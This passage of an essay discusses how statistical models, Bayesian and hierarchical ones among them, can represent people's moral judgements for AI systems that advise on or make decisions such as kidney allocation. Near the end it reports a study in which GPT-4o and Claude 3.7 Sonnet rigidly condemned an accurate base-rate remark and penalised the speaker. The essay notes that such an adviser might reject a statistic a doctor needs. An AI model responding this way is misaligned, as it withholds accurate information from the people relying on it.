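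A model with fixed weights does a poor job of representing people who change their minds. If someone gives dependents a weight of 0.6 in four answers, then reconsiders and gives them 0 in the next four, the model will settle near 0.3, a weight the person never held. A Bayesian model could let weights change over time, but it would still need a reason to prefer the later answers, which may or may not be wiser than the earlier ones.

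Instability in a person's answers to the same question also limits prediction, unlike the gap between opinion and rightness. If a person's choice between two patients varies at random and favours one of them 86% of the time, no model can predict that person's single answers with better than 86% accuracy. A Bayesian model can naturally represent this variation as a probability. Instability is less of a problem for advice, which might even improve if the adviser told a doctor, "Last week you chose the other patient."

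The interviewees seem to have wanted something like this division of labour. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following the computer's recommendation and so not having to feel guilty. If the computer is copying people's judgements, this could leave nobody feeling responsible for the decision.

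### Values people refuse to trade

The German commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but a weighted sum allows any consideration to be offset against any other. Giving life a very high weight solves this problem when outcomes are certain but fails when they involve risk.

Suppose a car journey is worth 1 to the passenger and has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. A system that maximises expected utility will approve the journey only if a death counts for less than 10 million. But then it must also accept one certain death in exchange for slightly more than 10 million convenient journeys. If a death counts as infinitely bad, the system can never approve a journey. The commission avoids both results by drawing a distinction that cannot be based on expected deaths alone. It accepts unavoidable residual risk if automated driving prevents more harm than it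 causes, but it does not let a car pick out a victim.

A designer could add the distinction as a rule about acts, using the penalty δ·D(a). The same difficulty then arises when the machine is uncertain whether an act breaks the rule. If δ is a billion, a one-in-a-million chance of a violation adds an expected penalty of 1,000, and the machine will do almost nothing. The alternative is to filter out forbidden options before the model ranks the rest, but the designer must then choose how probable a violation has to be for an option to be removed.

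The fault here lies in weighted sums, not in Bayes' rule, which can work with any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to choices. An observer could compare two hypotheses about Dina: that she would trade her privacy for a large enough payment, and that she would not trade it at any price. Someone willing to trade might refuse offers of $10, $1,000 and $100,000 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Someone unwilling to trade might refuse each with probability 0.95, allowing for error. If Dina refuses all three, the probability of those refusals is 0.857 if she is unwilling to trade and 0.045 if she is willing, a ratio of 19 to 1. The observer can never rule out that she would accept a price nobody has offered, so the model should treat her unwillingness to trade as probable, not proved.

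Other values besides rights also fit badly into a sum. Half of Keswani and colleagues' participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers or two. Others cared about time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that people on dialysis typically survive.

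One participant put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This sensible-sounding rule can produce choices that no utility function can represent. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and there are three patients.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

B beats A because the years are close and B has a dependent, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a difference of eight years is not close. No set of utilities can produce this cycle. Boerstler and colleagues note that their own statistical model assumes such cycles do not occur.

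A more flexible model could reproduce the cycle, but a machine that did so would give the kidney to a different patient depending on which two it compared first. Its decisions would be worse because it captured human judgement more faithfully. Keswani and colleagues want models to follow people's reasoning as well as their verdicts, partly to earn trust. That is a reasonable aim for a machine that advises. If the machine makes the decision, its designers need to work out, preferably with the people concerned, what it should do when people's judgements form a cycle.

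The harm to prediction may be small. Each interviewee judged only three pairs, too few to show how much accuracy a weighted sum would lose. When they saw descriptions of five ways of deciding, many picked adding up weights as closest to their own, though none of them could give precise weights.

### Judging a person by their group

Hierarchical models use data about a person's group to fill gaps in the data about that person. People can find this offensive even when the statistics are right.

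In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Since most American doctors are men and nurses perform some minor surgery, the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. Only 7% agreed, and 93% thought the two equally likely. Participants then rated a stranger who had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The stranger's average score for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence was 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another experiment, participants could share 30 cents with a stranger. They gave an average of 4 cents to one who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor and 10 cents to one who thought the two equally likely.

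Yet people made the same inference themselves when the researchers asked for probabilities. Before learning who had performed surgery, participants gave the man a 68.7% chance of being the doctor, on average, and the woman 29.6%. The man's figure rose to 86.4% among those who learned that he had operated, and the woman's to 78.0% among those who learned that she had. When the same people estimated probabilities about pilots and rated the stranger in the doctor scenario, even the stranger's harshest critics thought a man who spoke to air traffic control was more likely to be the pilot than a woman who did.

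Cao and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have been hypocrites. A sexist and a feminist statistician could both make the stranger's remark, and participants may have inferred, also from base rates, that a sexist was more likely to have made it. Condemnation was also limited for butchers, firefighters and construction workers, where at least a third of participants agreed with the stranger and ratings were close to neutral.

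Language models were harsher. Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). In the doctor scenario, both models always answered that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave the stranger an average score of 1.81, and Claude gave 1.00, the lowest possible. Both models condemned the remark about butchers as strongly as the one about doctors. When told they had money to share, Claude gave the stranger nothing, and GPT-4o gave almost as much as it gave someone who thought the probabilities were equal.

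Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own estimates partly undermine that charge. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who performs surgery would certainly be the doctor, whatever their gender, and the stranger would be wrong. The same reasoning applies to up to two fifths of the human participants, who also treated surgery as conclusive. The models' ratings are better evidence that they respond rigidly to remarks about gender than that they contradict themselves. An adviser that responds this way might reject an accurate statistic that a doctor needs.

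As with partial pooling, the group's influence should decrease as evidence about the individual increases. The probabilities below are based on the participants' average starting estimates.

| Strength of the evidence for "doctor" | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

In a hierarchical model of values, the group affects a person's predicted choices only through that person's weights, so once those weights are known, the group adds nothing to the prediction. People do not always ignore such information when they should. In *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) studied cases in which base rates affect people's judgements even though they no longer improve accuracy. A correctly built model would avoid that mistake, which counts in its favour.

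The harder cases are those where group membership does improve accuracy. Someone might reasonably object to a nurse who assumes from a patient's surname that the patient would refuse a blood transfusion or want relatives to make the decisions. The assumption can be statistically sound and still treat the patient as an example of a group, when the nurse could have asked. Designers can avoid using ethnic or religious groups by pooling everyone together, as Kim and colleagues did in their prediction test. But the model then assumes that a member of a minority holds the majority's values until there is evidence to the contrary, which is also an assumption about group membership.

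Asking first is the best remedy, and it may sacrifice little value. Suppose 95% of residents over 80 would endorse a robot opening an urgent letter, but only 60% of younger residents would. With the values from Edith's case, the robot should phone younger residents first but open older residents' letters without asking. One in 20 older residents would object, but the robot would never find out, because it used their age to decide that phoning them wasn't worthwhile. For older residents, opening the letter has an average value of 0.80 and phoning first has a value of 0.75, so phoning everyone would lose only 0.05 per older resident's letter.

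This objection applies most directly to hierarchical models, because they use group information by design, although a language model that adjusts its guesses to a person's apparent background does the same thing less visibly. The objection has little force against predicting how a whole population would vote, but it applies when the prediction concerns a particular person, even if the machine only gives advice. Cao and colleagues mention criminal trials, where the law forbids using group membership to assess guilt but judges and jurors may still do so in their heads. If a machine expressed this inference as a number, it would be easier to detect but also easier to rely on.
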